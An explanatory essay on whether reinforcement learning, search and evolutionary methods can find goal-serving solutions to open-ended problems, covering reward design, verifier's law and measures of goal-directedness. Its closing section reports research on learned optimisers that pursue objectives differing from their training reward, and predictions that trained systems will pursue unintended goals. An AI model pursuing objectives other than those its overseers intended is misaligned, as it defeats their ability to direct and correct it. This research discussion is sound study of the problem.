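# Whether AI systems that learn by trial and error can be expected to find goal-directed solutions to open-ended problems

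## How machines learn by trial and error

In trial-and-error learning, a computer program produces varied attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and keeps the better-scoring attempts or makes similar ones more likely. Such programs play Go better than any person and have improved on published results in mathematics. Many researchers infer that a system able to measure whether a result meets a target will also find solutions that serve a goal on open-ended problems, where nobody has fixed in advance the test, the set of possible answers or the concepts to use. The question is how far, if at all, success on tasks with a ready-made test carries over to problems without one.

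These methods repeat three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. Variation produces different attempts, and an evaluator scores each one. The evaluator may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a person or another model, and its score is called the reward. Selective retention carries the better-scoring attempts, or a tendency to produce them, into the next round. When a program computes the reward, for instance by comparing an answer with a known one or by running tests on code, practitioners call it a verifiable reward. The program verifies only the condition that somebody wrote into it, so code can pass every test and still fail to do what its users need.

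W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, gave an example in *Design for a Brain* that shows how much faster trial and error becomes when partial successes can be detected and kept. Suppose someone must set 1,000 on/off switches to one particular combination, and each test takes a second. If a test reveals only whether the whole combination is right, random testing will take something like 2^1000 seconds, which is more than 10^301. If each switch shows whether it is in the right position, the person can go through them one at a time, leave the correct ones alone, and finish in about 500 seconds on average. Testing all the switches at once, each with its own signal, takes one second.

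Psychologists described this loop long before engineers built it. The blog post *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020) traces the idea to the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, who wrote in the 1850s of learning by "groping and experiment", and to the British psychologist Conway Lloyd Morgan, who used the term "trial and error" in 1894 for what he had observed in animals. Morgan had watched his terrier Tony learn to open a garden gate through a series of approximations, though the finished trick looked like insight to anyone who saw only that. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes, timed their escapes, and drew his Law of Effect from the results. Under this law, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, responses that bring an animal satisfaction become more likely to recur in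 the same situation, and responses that bring discomfort become less likely to. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, extended the principle much further in his 1960 paper "Blind variation and selective retention in creative thought as in other knowledge processes". He held that one process underlies every gain in knowledge, including scientific discovery. By "blind" he meant that whatever produces the variants has no foreknowledge of which one will succeed, not that the variants are random. The paper set off half a century of controversy, and *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021) points out that it divided both philosophers and psychologists.

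### Where the loop runs

In reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error loop runs during training and adjusts a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action or output. The policy is now usually a neural network. Its actions are moves in a Go program, or the fragments of text that make up an answer in a language model. RL changes the policy to raise its expected reward, which is the average reward it would collect over many attempts. The individual attempts can then be discarded, because training retains only the policy with its changed probabilities.

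Search runs the loop on a single problem and can leave the policy unchanged. A program might generate ten thousand candidate proofs, run a checker on each and keep the one that passes. The next problem starts from the same policy, unless someone trains the policy on the results. Many systems combine search with learning, including DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Around 1990, the computer scientist Richard Sutton had already described an architecture named Dyna that alternated between trials in the world and trials on a learned model of the world. On a navigation task, a simple version of Dyna learned by trial and error while also learning the model and using it to plan routes.

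Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate solutions. They alter or recombine the high scorers, score the offspring and drop the weak ones, so improvements accumulate across generations. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works in roughly this way, using language models to alter computer code.

A reported success can come from a trained policy that performs well on new problems with no evaluator present, or from a long search that uses the policy and an evaluator together. A record produced by such a search is good evidence about how the two perform together, but much weaker evidence about what the policy could do alone.

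### One update in numbers

The gradient bandit algorithm is about the smallest RL method that shows the mechanism. (The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit: the learner repeatedly picks one of several levers and sees what it pays.) The policy stores a number H(a), the preference, for each action a, and turns preferences into probabilities with the soft-max formula:

π(a) = exp(H(a)) / [sum of exp(H(b)) over all actions b]

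Only the differences between preferences matter. Adding 1,000 to all of them leaves every probability where it was, as McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) notes. Suppose now that the learner tries action A and receives reward R. The update, in the form that the code notebook *0208 Gradient Bandit* gives, is:

H(A) increases by α × (R − B) × (1 − π(A))

H(a) decreases by α × (R − B) × π(a), for every other action a

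Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and B is a baseline, commonly the average reward so far.

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions whose preferences are both 0, so each has probability 0.5. The learning rate is 1 and the baseline is 0. The learner happens to try the first action, and the evaluator returns a reward of 1. The first preference rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the second falls by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The first action's new probability is exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)), or 1.649 / 2.255, which is about 0.73. If the learner repeats the action and receives another reward of 1, the preference rises by only 0.27 and the probability rises to about 0.82, because the steps shrink as the probability approaches 1.

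The effect of a failure depends on the baseline. If the learner starts over, tries the second action and receives a reward of 0, a baseline of 0 leaves its preferences unchanged. With a baseline of 0.5, the same failure lowers the preference for the second action by 0.25 and raises the preference for the first by 0.25. The probability of the first action then rises to about 0.62, even though the learner has never tried it.

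Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh derive this rule as gradient ascent on expected reward, meaning that the preferences move in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. If the first of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the second always gives 0, expected reward equals the probability of choosing the first action. When that probability is 0.5, the slope of expected reward with respect to the first preference is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The update (with baseline 0) adds 0.5 to that preference when the first action is chosen and nothing when the second is, so the average update is also 0.25. A single update can move the preferences in the wrong direction when rewards are noisy, but the average update is in the direction that increases expected reward.

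The rule uses only the numerical reward, not the reason an action earned it or what the person who chose the reward wanted. The same idea therefore works with a neural network in place of two preferences and a written proof in place of a lever. Relying only on this number also creates weaknesses. The learner almost never tries an action whose probability is close to zero, so that action's reward, however large, almost never affects learning. And when every attempt earns the same reward as the baseline, R − B is zero and learning stops.

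Both problems are common in practice. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method many developers use on language models, the baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question, so if all the answers fail, the model has nothing to learn from. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) lists a reward stuck at zero among the standard failures and recommends partial credit. This is also Ashby's remedy, in which the evaluator reports which switches are already right.

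### Imitation and the missing evaluation

Large language models get most of their knowledge from supervised training rather than trial and error. The model receives examples that people produced, and each step makes those examples more probable. Applied to the two-action policy, the standard supervised rule raises the preference for the demonstrated action by α × (1 − π) and lowers the other by α × π. This is the RL update without the reward term. The data, rather than the learner's own trials, determine which action is reinforced. If the demonstrator picks the second action, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73 whether or not that action works.

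Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award for his work on RL, discussed this difference in a 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery". According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and argued that purely generative models lack evaluation above all. They easily produce variety, but supervised training measures likeness to existing examples, which can't be used to distinguish good new ideas from bad ones because both differ from the examples. A novelty that goes unrecognised, Sutton said, "flickers away and is lost". He allows that the evaluation may come from outside the model, as when a user picks the best of several generated images, or from a clear goal such as checkmate, a formally valid proof or a program that runs. He also grants that imitation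 is often all that anyone wants, as with a summary, which should not contain new facts.

This is correct about the training rule, as the struck-out reward term shows, but it would go too far as a claim about everything a trained model can do. People write reviews, corrections and marked-up proofs as well as finished work, and a model that imitates such text can grade an attempt to some degree. Campbell argued that human guesses so often beat chance because earlier rounds of variation and selection had supplied the knowledge behind them. For a language model, people carried out most of those earlier rounds, and the text they kept contains the results. It is much less clear whether grades learned from that text remain reliable for work unlike anything in it.

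The obvious reply to Sutton is that developers no longer stop at imitation. Verma divides the further training of a language model into three stages. Supervised fine-tuning on examples teaches the form of an answer. Preference tuning then adjusts the model towards outputs that people favour, commonly using a learned model of their preferences to score the outputs. In the last stage, RL scores outputs with a program, such as a unit test or an exact match with a known answer. Verma credits DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with showing that reward alone can develop reasoning, though the underlying network had already learned from a great deal of human text. The order matters because imitation makes passing attempts common enough for the evaluator to find some. Verma advises getting the supervised stage right before using RL.

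Sutton's position is already compatible with most of this. According to The Decoder, his criticism applies to "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that do not evaluate their own output as they run, and his examples of systems capable of true discovery include AlphaGo, the proof-writing system AlphaProof and the programming assistant Claude Code, which is built on a language model. He also lists AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, though it fits less well because DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning on structures that experimenters had already determined. The disagreement is therefore narrower than whether language models can discover anything, and it has two parts.

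One part concerns how long learning goes on. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) contrasts today's learning from human data with a future of learning from experience, which he expects to be more powerful because it can continually add new knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with him and his former student, he says more bluntly that a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change once the model is in use. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that assistants do store memories and learn within a conversation. She has a point, because a coding assistant that writes a program, runs the tests and revises it is running the whole trial-and-error loop. But it does so as search, so what it finds lasts only as long as the conversation or the stored notes, and reaches the policy only if a developer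 later trains on it. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so they have a stake in how serious this gap looks.

The other part is who supplies the evaluation. Javed argued in the same interview that people still have to decide which data is good when training data is synthetic, as it is at many laboratories that generate it with programs. Huang suggested using the training curve to decide. Javed asked in return who would generate the data if all the engineers went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that must navigate by echolocation, like a bat. Somebody would first have to work out what data would be useful, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could do without that person. When Huang pointed to self-driving cars that learned mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had presumably built the simulator, seen where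 it differed from real roads and fixed it, probably several times. If he is right, the engineers were improving the simulator by their own trial and error while the machine learned by its own, and people evaluated the simulator. Sutton raised a similar worry in 2001, when he asked whether people or the machine should be responsible for keeping an AI system's knowledge correct.

For Go or formal proof, people can do this outer work once, by writing down the rules, and the machine can then run millions of trials without further human help. Scientific research has no such set of rules. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* is a venture investor's account of a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind. According to this account, researchers are good at searching for anything they can measure, but do not yet know how to measure what makes a discovery good.

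## The argument from measurable targets

The inference from measurable targets to useful solutions rests on four premises:

1. The problem has a test that the system can apply.
2. Trials guided by the test will reach a passing result with the resources available.
3. A passing result serves the goal.
4. Open-ended problems also allow such a test.

If all four premises are true, trial-and-error systems will find solutions that serve a goal on open-ended problems. Premises 1 to 3 are enough for problems that come with a test, as Go does, and premise 4 is needed to extend the conclusion to problems that don't. All four premises must also hold for the same test. For example, a research funder could easily satisfy premise 4 by scoring papers on their citation counts, but premise 3 would then be doubtful, because researchers cite papers for many reasons besides their being right.

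Each premise needs different evidence. Judging premise 1 means finding out whether a check exists, what resources it takes and who runs it. Premise 2 depends on the theory of search and on the track record of actual systems, including failed runs. Premise 3 needs a second measure of the goal that wasn't used to select the result, because a test can't detect its own gaps. Premise 4 requires people to try writing tests for open-ended problems and see how well those tests work. A Go program's victories are strong evidence for premise 2 in Go. They provide little evidence about premise 3, because the rules of Go define winning and so passing the test is the goal, and no evidence about premise 4.

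The conclusion can also be stated more or less strongly. The weakest version is that a system can find a solution in principle, given unlimited time. A stronger version is that it will find one in practice, and the strongest is that it will do so for any goal worth having. Much of the disagreement over the argument comes from treating support for one version as support for another.

### Problems that come with a test

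In 1952 John McCarthy gave premise 1 a precise form in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, published in 1956. He called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions that confirms any correct one in a finite number of steps. The test may run forever on an incorrect solution. Since a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can carry out any such test, solving the problem amounts to running a function backwards: given a function f and a desired result r, find an input n for which f(n) = r.

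A machine can always do this if a solution exists. It has to limit the number of steps it spends on each candidate and come back later, because the test might never finish on a wrong one. One schedule runs candidate 1 for one step in round 1, then candidates 1 and 2 for two steps each in round 2, then candidates 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on. If candidate 5 is correct and its test takes 12 steps, the machine will find it in round 12, after at most 650 steps. If there is no solution, the machine runs forever, and no general procedure can determine when it should stop.

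McCarthy thought this method had little practical value. He compared it to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order. He thought such methods were flawed mainly because they have no concept of partial success, so the machine can't detect when it is close to a solution. He suggested first testing a solving procedure on simpler problems with known solutions. In a 1982 commentary, he recalled that the idea had not seemed promising even at the time, and pointed out that methods that work backwards from the test use no facts about the subject or the world.

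*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the plan for the workshop that launched the field, contains the same warning. McCarthy and his colleagues noted that one can solve a well-defined problem by trying all possible answers in order, but that this is inefficient. They wanted a theory of the size of a calculation partly to justify ruling the method out. A few years later, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky called all such problems trivial "in one sense", since a blind search will eventually solve any that has a solution, but added that this search takes far too long for any problem worthy of the name. The founders of the field thus accepted that blind search can solve these problems in principle, but denied that this settled anything in practice.

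Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned the idea into a definition in 1976. On their account, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. This answers a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, in which Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is. A person can know how to recognise something without knowing how to produce it. Chess players know what checkmate is, and a program can list the legal moves in any position, but nobody has a procedure that generates only winning moves. Newell and Simon left open how a system finds a suitable space of candidates, which is very important for premise 4.

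McCarthy also remarked that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. Some have more or less satisfactory answers, and nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether a better one exists. For such problems, Minsky considered a weaker kind of evaluator, a comparator that picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator doesn't define a goal, but it does define progress as long as its choices never form a cycle, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. A machine can then look for the best attempt it can find within a time limit. Even with a good comparator, the machine needs a way to estimate which untried attempts resemble the good ones if it is to improve on exhaustive search.

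In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) shifted the emphasis from checking answers to checking knowledge. His verification principle holds that a system can build up and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Programmers gave many early chess machines rules about which moves suit which positions, but as the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, instead checked each move by searching ahead. But people had tuned the function it used to score positions, and it could not assess that function itself, whereas the backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own.

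Sutton's principle states a necessary condition for reliable knowledge, so it supports the need for a test but not premise 2. A system may be able to verify a solution it will never find. The Deep Blue example also shows that premise 1 is a matter of degree, because a system can check some of what it relies on and take the rest from its programmers.

### Reward is enough

Sutton and three DeepMind colleagues later made a much more ambitious claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that acts only to keep its hunger down needs perception to identify good nuts, memory and planning to store and recover them, and even some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where they are. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters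 if the environment is rich enough. A reward of +1 for each round pebble might lead an agent to study the tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles.

This hypothesis covers what reward-maximising behaviour would include, but not how to obtain it. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence through trial and error. They offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they grant that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. As evidence, they cite AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and learned chess by the same method, along with agents that learned Atari games and robotic gripping. These settings all have a ready-made score and, as Silver and colleagues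 acknowledge, are far narrower than the natural world.

Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim is so vague it is almost meaningless, and that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis, which is true almost by definition, since if earning a high reward in an environment requires some ability, then an agent that earns one has that ability. The criticism is less fair when applied to the conjecture, which could turn out to be false.

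Even if the conjecture is true, premise 3 would still be open, because the pebble collector would use all its intelligence to collect pebbles, and anyone who wanted something else would have to find a reward that measures it. Silver and colleagues think that human feedback can provide such a reward even for "I'll know it when I see it" goals. That is a claim about premise 4, and it holds only where the person can recognize a good result when they see one.

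### Can one number express any goal?

The reward hypothesis, an older idea of Sutton's, addresses premise 4 more directly. It holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from their own hypothesis, but critics have attacked both. If no reward can express a particular goal, a reward-maximising learner could not be trained to pursue it.

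In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to representing reward as a single number. They accept that such a reward can account for learning, imitation and the beginnings of language. But they argue that intelligent agents constantly balance conflicting objectives, and that animals evolved separate systems for doing so. Pain requires an immediate response, for example, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Evolution may select only for reproduction, but the animals it produced pursue food, water, company and sex, usually without representing reproduction as a goal.

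Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum of scores can rule out a good compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose a taxi service has three driving policies and scores each for safety and punctuality. Policy A scores 10 and 0, policy B scores 0 and 10, and policy C scores 4 and 4. With a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on punctuality, A's total is 10w, B's is 10(1 − w), and C's is 4. Either A or B always totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects C, although most passengers would probably want it.

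A different formula selects C. If the reward at the end of a journey is the lower of the two scores, C receives 4 and the others receive 0. The objection therefore rules out fixed weights, but it is a much weaker argument against using a single number at all. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single number cannot represent every preference. For example, it cannot represent the ordering if even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in punctuality and both vary continuously. They also make a practical point that still holds under the new formula. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when the desired trade-off changes, while an agent that has seen only the total lacks the information to do so.

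*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studied a different limit. A Markov reward, the standard kind in RL, depends only on the latest step, and the paper proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. For example, a robot alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each. Its task is to press different colours in the two rooms, in either arrangement. A reward for this task would have to make red-green and green-red equally good, and better than red-red and green-green. Red-green is better than red-red only if green gets a higher reward than red in the second room. Green-red is better than green-green only if red gets a higher reward than green there. Both can't be true, so no Markov reward expresses this task.

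Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward. They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the system will operate may therefore be unable to write the reward, and designers doing open-ended work tend to be in that position.

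A reply came from a group that includes two of the same researchers. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treated a goal as a set of preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories, and worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. There are five conditions, of which four come from the classical theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the preferences give a verdict, which may be indifference, on every pair of options.
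- Transitivity: the preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: a preference between two options stays the same when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.
- Continuity: for any middling option, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.

The fifth condition is new. Putting the same step in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step. The value u of a history then follows the rule

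u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is the next step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The two-room task violates the fifth condition because which button is better in the second room depends on what the robot pressed in the first, and a discount can shrink a difference but can't reverse it. The problem goes away if the robot's current state includes the last colour it pressed, because the robot can then be rewarded for changing colour.

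Goals that penalise risk can need the same repair. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the coin's result, its total is always 1 and the variance is zero. A designer who subtracts more than 2 points from the average per unit of variance will prefer the second policy, which the agent can follow only if it remembers the coin's result. In general, the four classical conditions already guarantee that a reward exists, namely the change in value at each step, but computing it can require the entire history. Abel and colleagues therefore found mostly a limit on rewards without memory.

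The objection about multiple objectives is harder to settle, because Bowling and colleagues answer it partly by narrowing what counts as a goal. They show that some constrained objectives violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest expected profit while keeping its expected energy use within a quota. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the quota, and plan B earns 2 but exceeds the quota by 1, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides between the chosen plan and an idle day, which earns nothing and stays 1 under the quota. With plan B the expected energy use is exactly the quota and the expected profit is 1, while with plan A the expected profit is only 0.5, so the firm now prefers B. In rational choice theory this reversal is an error, but a firm with an energy quota doesn't look irrational, and one could as easily conclude that the axioms exclude some sensible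 goals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) returns to multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks and gives necessary and sufficient conditions where Abel and colleagues had given counterexamples.

Of the five conditions, completeness is the most demanding for premise 4. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing a reward from any preferences that meet their conditions, but someone must already have those preferences. People starting open-ended research often can't say whether they would prefer one unfamiliar theory to another, and may not yet have the concepts to describe either. A reward function can therefore exist for every goal that meets the conditions without anyone being able to write one for the goal at hand.

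### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei stated the claim about practice without any of these qualifications in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He observed that many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. His law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable it is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify".

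Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth), a check takes seconds (fast), many checks can run at the same time (scalable), the result closely tracks the quality of the solution (low noise), and many solutions to the same problem can easily be ranked (continuous reward). His example of a task with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size, a packing problem of the sort that AlphaEvolve worked on. A program can check the arrangement for overlaps in moments, and a smaller outer hexagon is better. A new diet is easy to propose, but it isn't fast to check because finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

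The list rests on a sound mechanism. Quick and plentiful checks allow many updates, low noise keeps those updates in the right direction, and graded rewards let learning continue when no attempt fully succeeds. The word "possible" is a bigger problem. If it means only that a solution exists, then Ashby's 1,000 switches, with a test that reports only complete success, refute the law, because each test is quick but the search is hopeless. If it means that AI can solve the task, the law is true by definition. The useful reading lies somewhere between these, perhaps that a feasible amount of computing could find a solution, but then nobody can tell in advance which tasks the law covers.

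The switches lack Wei's fifth property, so he could exclude them. But he concedes that most benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks for AI, also lack it, because each answer is either right or wrong. He proposes averaging the results over many examples. That works for a benchmark with a thousand questions, but not for a single open problem, where every attempt scores zero until one succeeds.

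Wei claims less about premises 3 and 4 than the name of his law suggests. He assumes that passing results serve the goal when he requires low noise, so the law can't be evidence that they do. He notes that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a good set of software tests, but an answer key requires somebody to have solved the problem already. He also predicts a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at the tasks that people can easily verify.

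His main evidence is that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also notes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence considerably, because if researchers adopt only easily checked tasks, the record contains almost no others for comparison and can't show how much of the progress is due to verifiability. Researchers probably also lose interest in a benchmark on which every system keeps scoring zero, so easily checked tasks that are far beyond current systems would tend to drop out of the record too. A fairer test would start from a list of easily checked tasks made before anyone knew which ones machines could solve, and would count failures as well as successes.

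## What "goal-directed" means for a solution and for a system

If the argument from measurable targets works, trial and error will find solutions that serve a goal. This is easily mistaken for a claim that the systems themselves have goals, because people use "goal-directed" to describe at least three things: a result that serves a goal, behaviour that corrects itself towards a goal, and a system that represents a goal and plans for it.

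In 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with antennas designed by an evolutionary program. The program, written by a team at NASA's Ames Research Center, varied the bends in a piece of wire, simulated how each candidate would radiate, and kept the better ones. The bends in the final antenna are there because they helped candidates meet the mission's radio requirements, which makes the antenna a goal-directed solution. But the antenna doesn't pursue a goal itself, and it would have kept its shape even if the requirements had changed after launch.

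A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set temperature and switches the heater on or off. If someone opens a window, it runs the heater for longer. It is goal-directed because it adjusts its behaviour to reach an end when circumstances change, although it makes no predictions. A chess program such as Deep Blue contains a description of its end, checkmate, and plans for it by working through possible moves and replies and picking the move with the best predicted outcome.

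A system can plan without being a good solution to anyone's problem. If a programmer reversed the sign of a chess program's position scores by mistake, the program would plan just as thoroughly to lose. For most of the argument, only the antenna's kind of goal-directedness matters, since a proof or a wire can serve a goal without pursuing one. The other kinds matter when trial and error produces a policy that will keep acting, because its behaviour in new circumstances depends on what, if anything, it adjusts towards.

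### Feedback and adaptation

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases a general account of purpose on self-correction. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of wartime work, in which Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they proposed to ignore what is inside an object and study only how its output relates to its input.

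On this account, a clock is not purposeful, although people design clocks for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. It steers by negative feedback, which means it uses its remaining error to correct its course. Feedback doesn't guarantee success. A machine chasing a moving light may overcorrect each time it overshoots, swinging more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished simple pursuit from prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be.

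They admitted that their definition of purpose was vague, since it covers any behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett later based his own account, which he called the intentional stance, on interpretation. He argued that we are justified in crediting a system with goals and beliefs to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it will do. For example, it is far easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking what a good player would do than by tracing its code. Physics alone is enough to predict what the antenna will do, so crediting it with goals adds nothing.

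An account based only on what a system does can mistake a lucky accident for goal-directedness. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that one earlier formal version of Dennett's idea could wrongly class it as an agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes the rock, which would not change if the pipe were wider, but includes a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

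They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four, the two probabilities swap and left becomes the better choice. The mouse passes the test if it switches to left after enough trials on the new ice.

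A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool instead. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the RL training process as an agent, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They generally don't count the finished policy as an agent, because it no longer changes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The evolved antenna is an extreme case because all the adjustment happened during the search that produced it.

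A policy with fixed weights can still adapt, provided it receives information about the effects of its actions and has learned to use it. For example, a controller trained in many rooms, some with reversed heaters, could learn to switch the heater on briefly, measure the temperature, and act accordingly. It would then adapt to a reversed heater without further training.

### A score for goal-directedness

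MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, a rule U that assigns a value to each outcome, than by assuming that it chooses at random. To avoid counting only perfect agents, they allow for every level of competence. For a single decision the prediction is

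p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / [sum of exp(β × U(b)) over all actions b]

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a. This is the soft-max formula of the gradient bandit, with β × U(a) in place of the preference. When β is 0 the formula predicts random choice, and as β grows it predicts ever more reliable pursuit of U. The score is

the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log p(a) − log(1/n)]

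where n is the number of options and the average runs over the choices that the system actually makes. With several decisions in a row the terms add up, and the value of an action then includes what later choices can bring.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best β is log 2, because it gives the correct probability of going towards the cheese, exp(log 2) / (exp(log 2) + exp(−log 2)) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random prediction gives log 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that chose at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. One that always ran away would also score 0.69, since a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott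 and colleagues accept this because they mean the score to reflect how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

Reaching an easy target is weak evidence that a system was pursuing it. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to as many as four and scored how goal-directed the best policy was for each version. The score for the actual reward fell as the goal widened, because more policies would have done well by luck.

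The measure depends heavily on which outcomes one examines. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to take exactly the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. The score also covers only the circumstances in which someone observed the system. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one would get the full 0.69 per decision, although it fails the rewired-heater test. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate a system's true goals from those that only fit its past behaviour.

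### Does selecting for success produce goals?

An RL update makes rewarded actions more probable, but that doesn't determine whether the resulting network is a collection of habits or something that plans. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap is optimised for holding water in, because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't optimise anything itself. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is such a search, and if the network it produces also runs one, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

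A learned optimiser has whatever objective produced good performance during training. Nobody specifies this objective, so it may differ from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that had learned the second objective would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

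Hubinger and colleagues use the human brain as their main example of a learned optimiser. Evolution selected organisms roughly for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, follow inherited heuristics, but humans plan, and some plan not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. It shows that selection can produce planners with their own objectives, but not how often machine learning will. They describe the conditions under which this happens as very poorly understood.

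Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned of extinction from AI, make a stronger prediction. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training for success on hard problems will produce systems that act as though they want things, because a system that finds a way round each obstacle succeeds more often than one that gives up. They add that such systems are unlikely to end up pursuing what their trainers intended.

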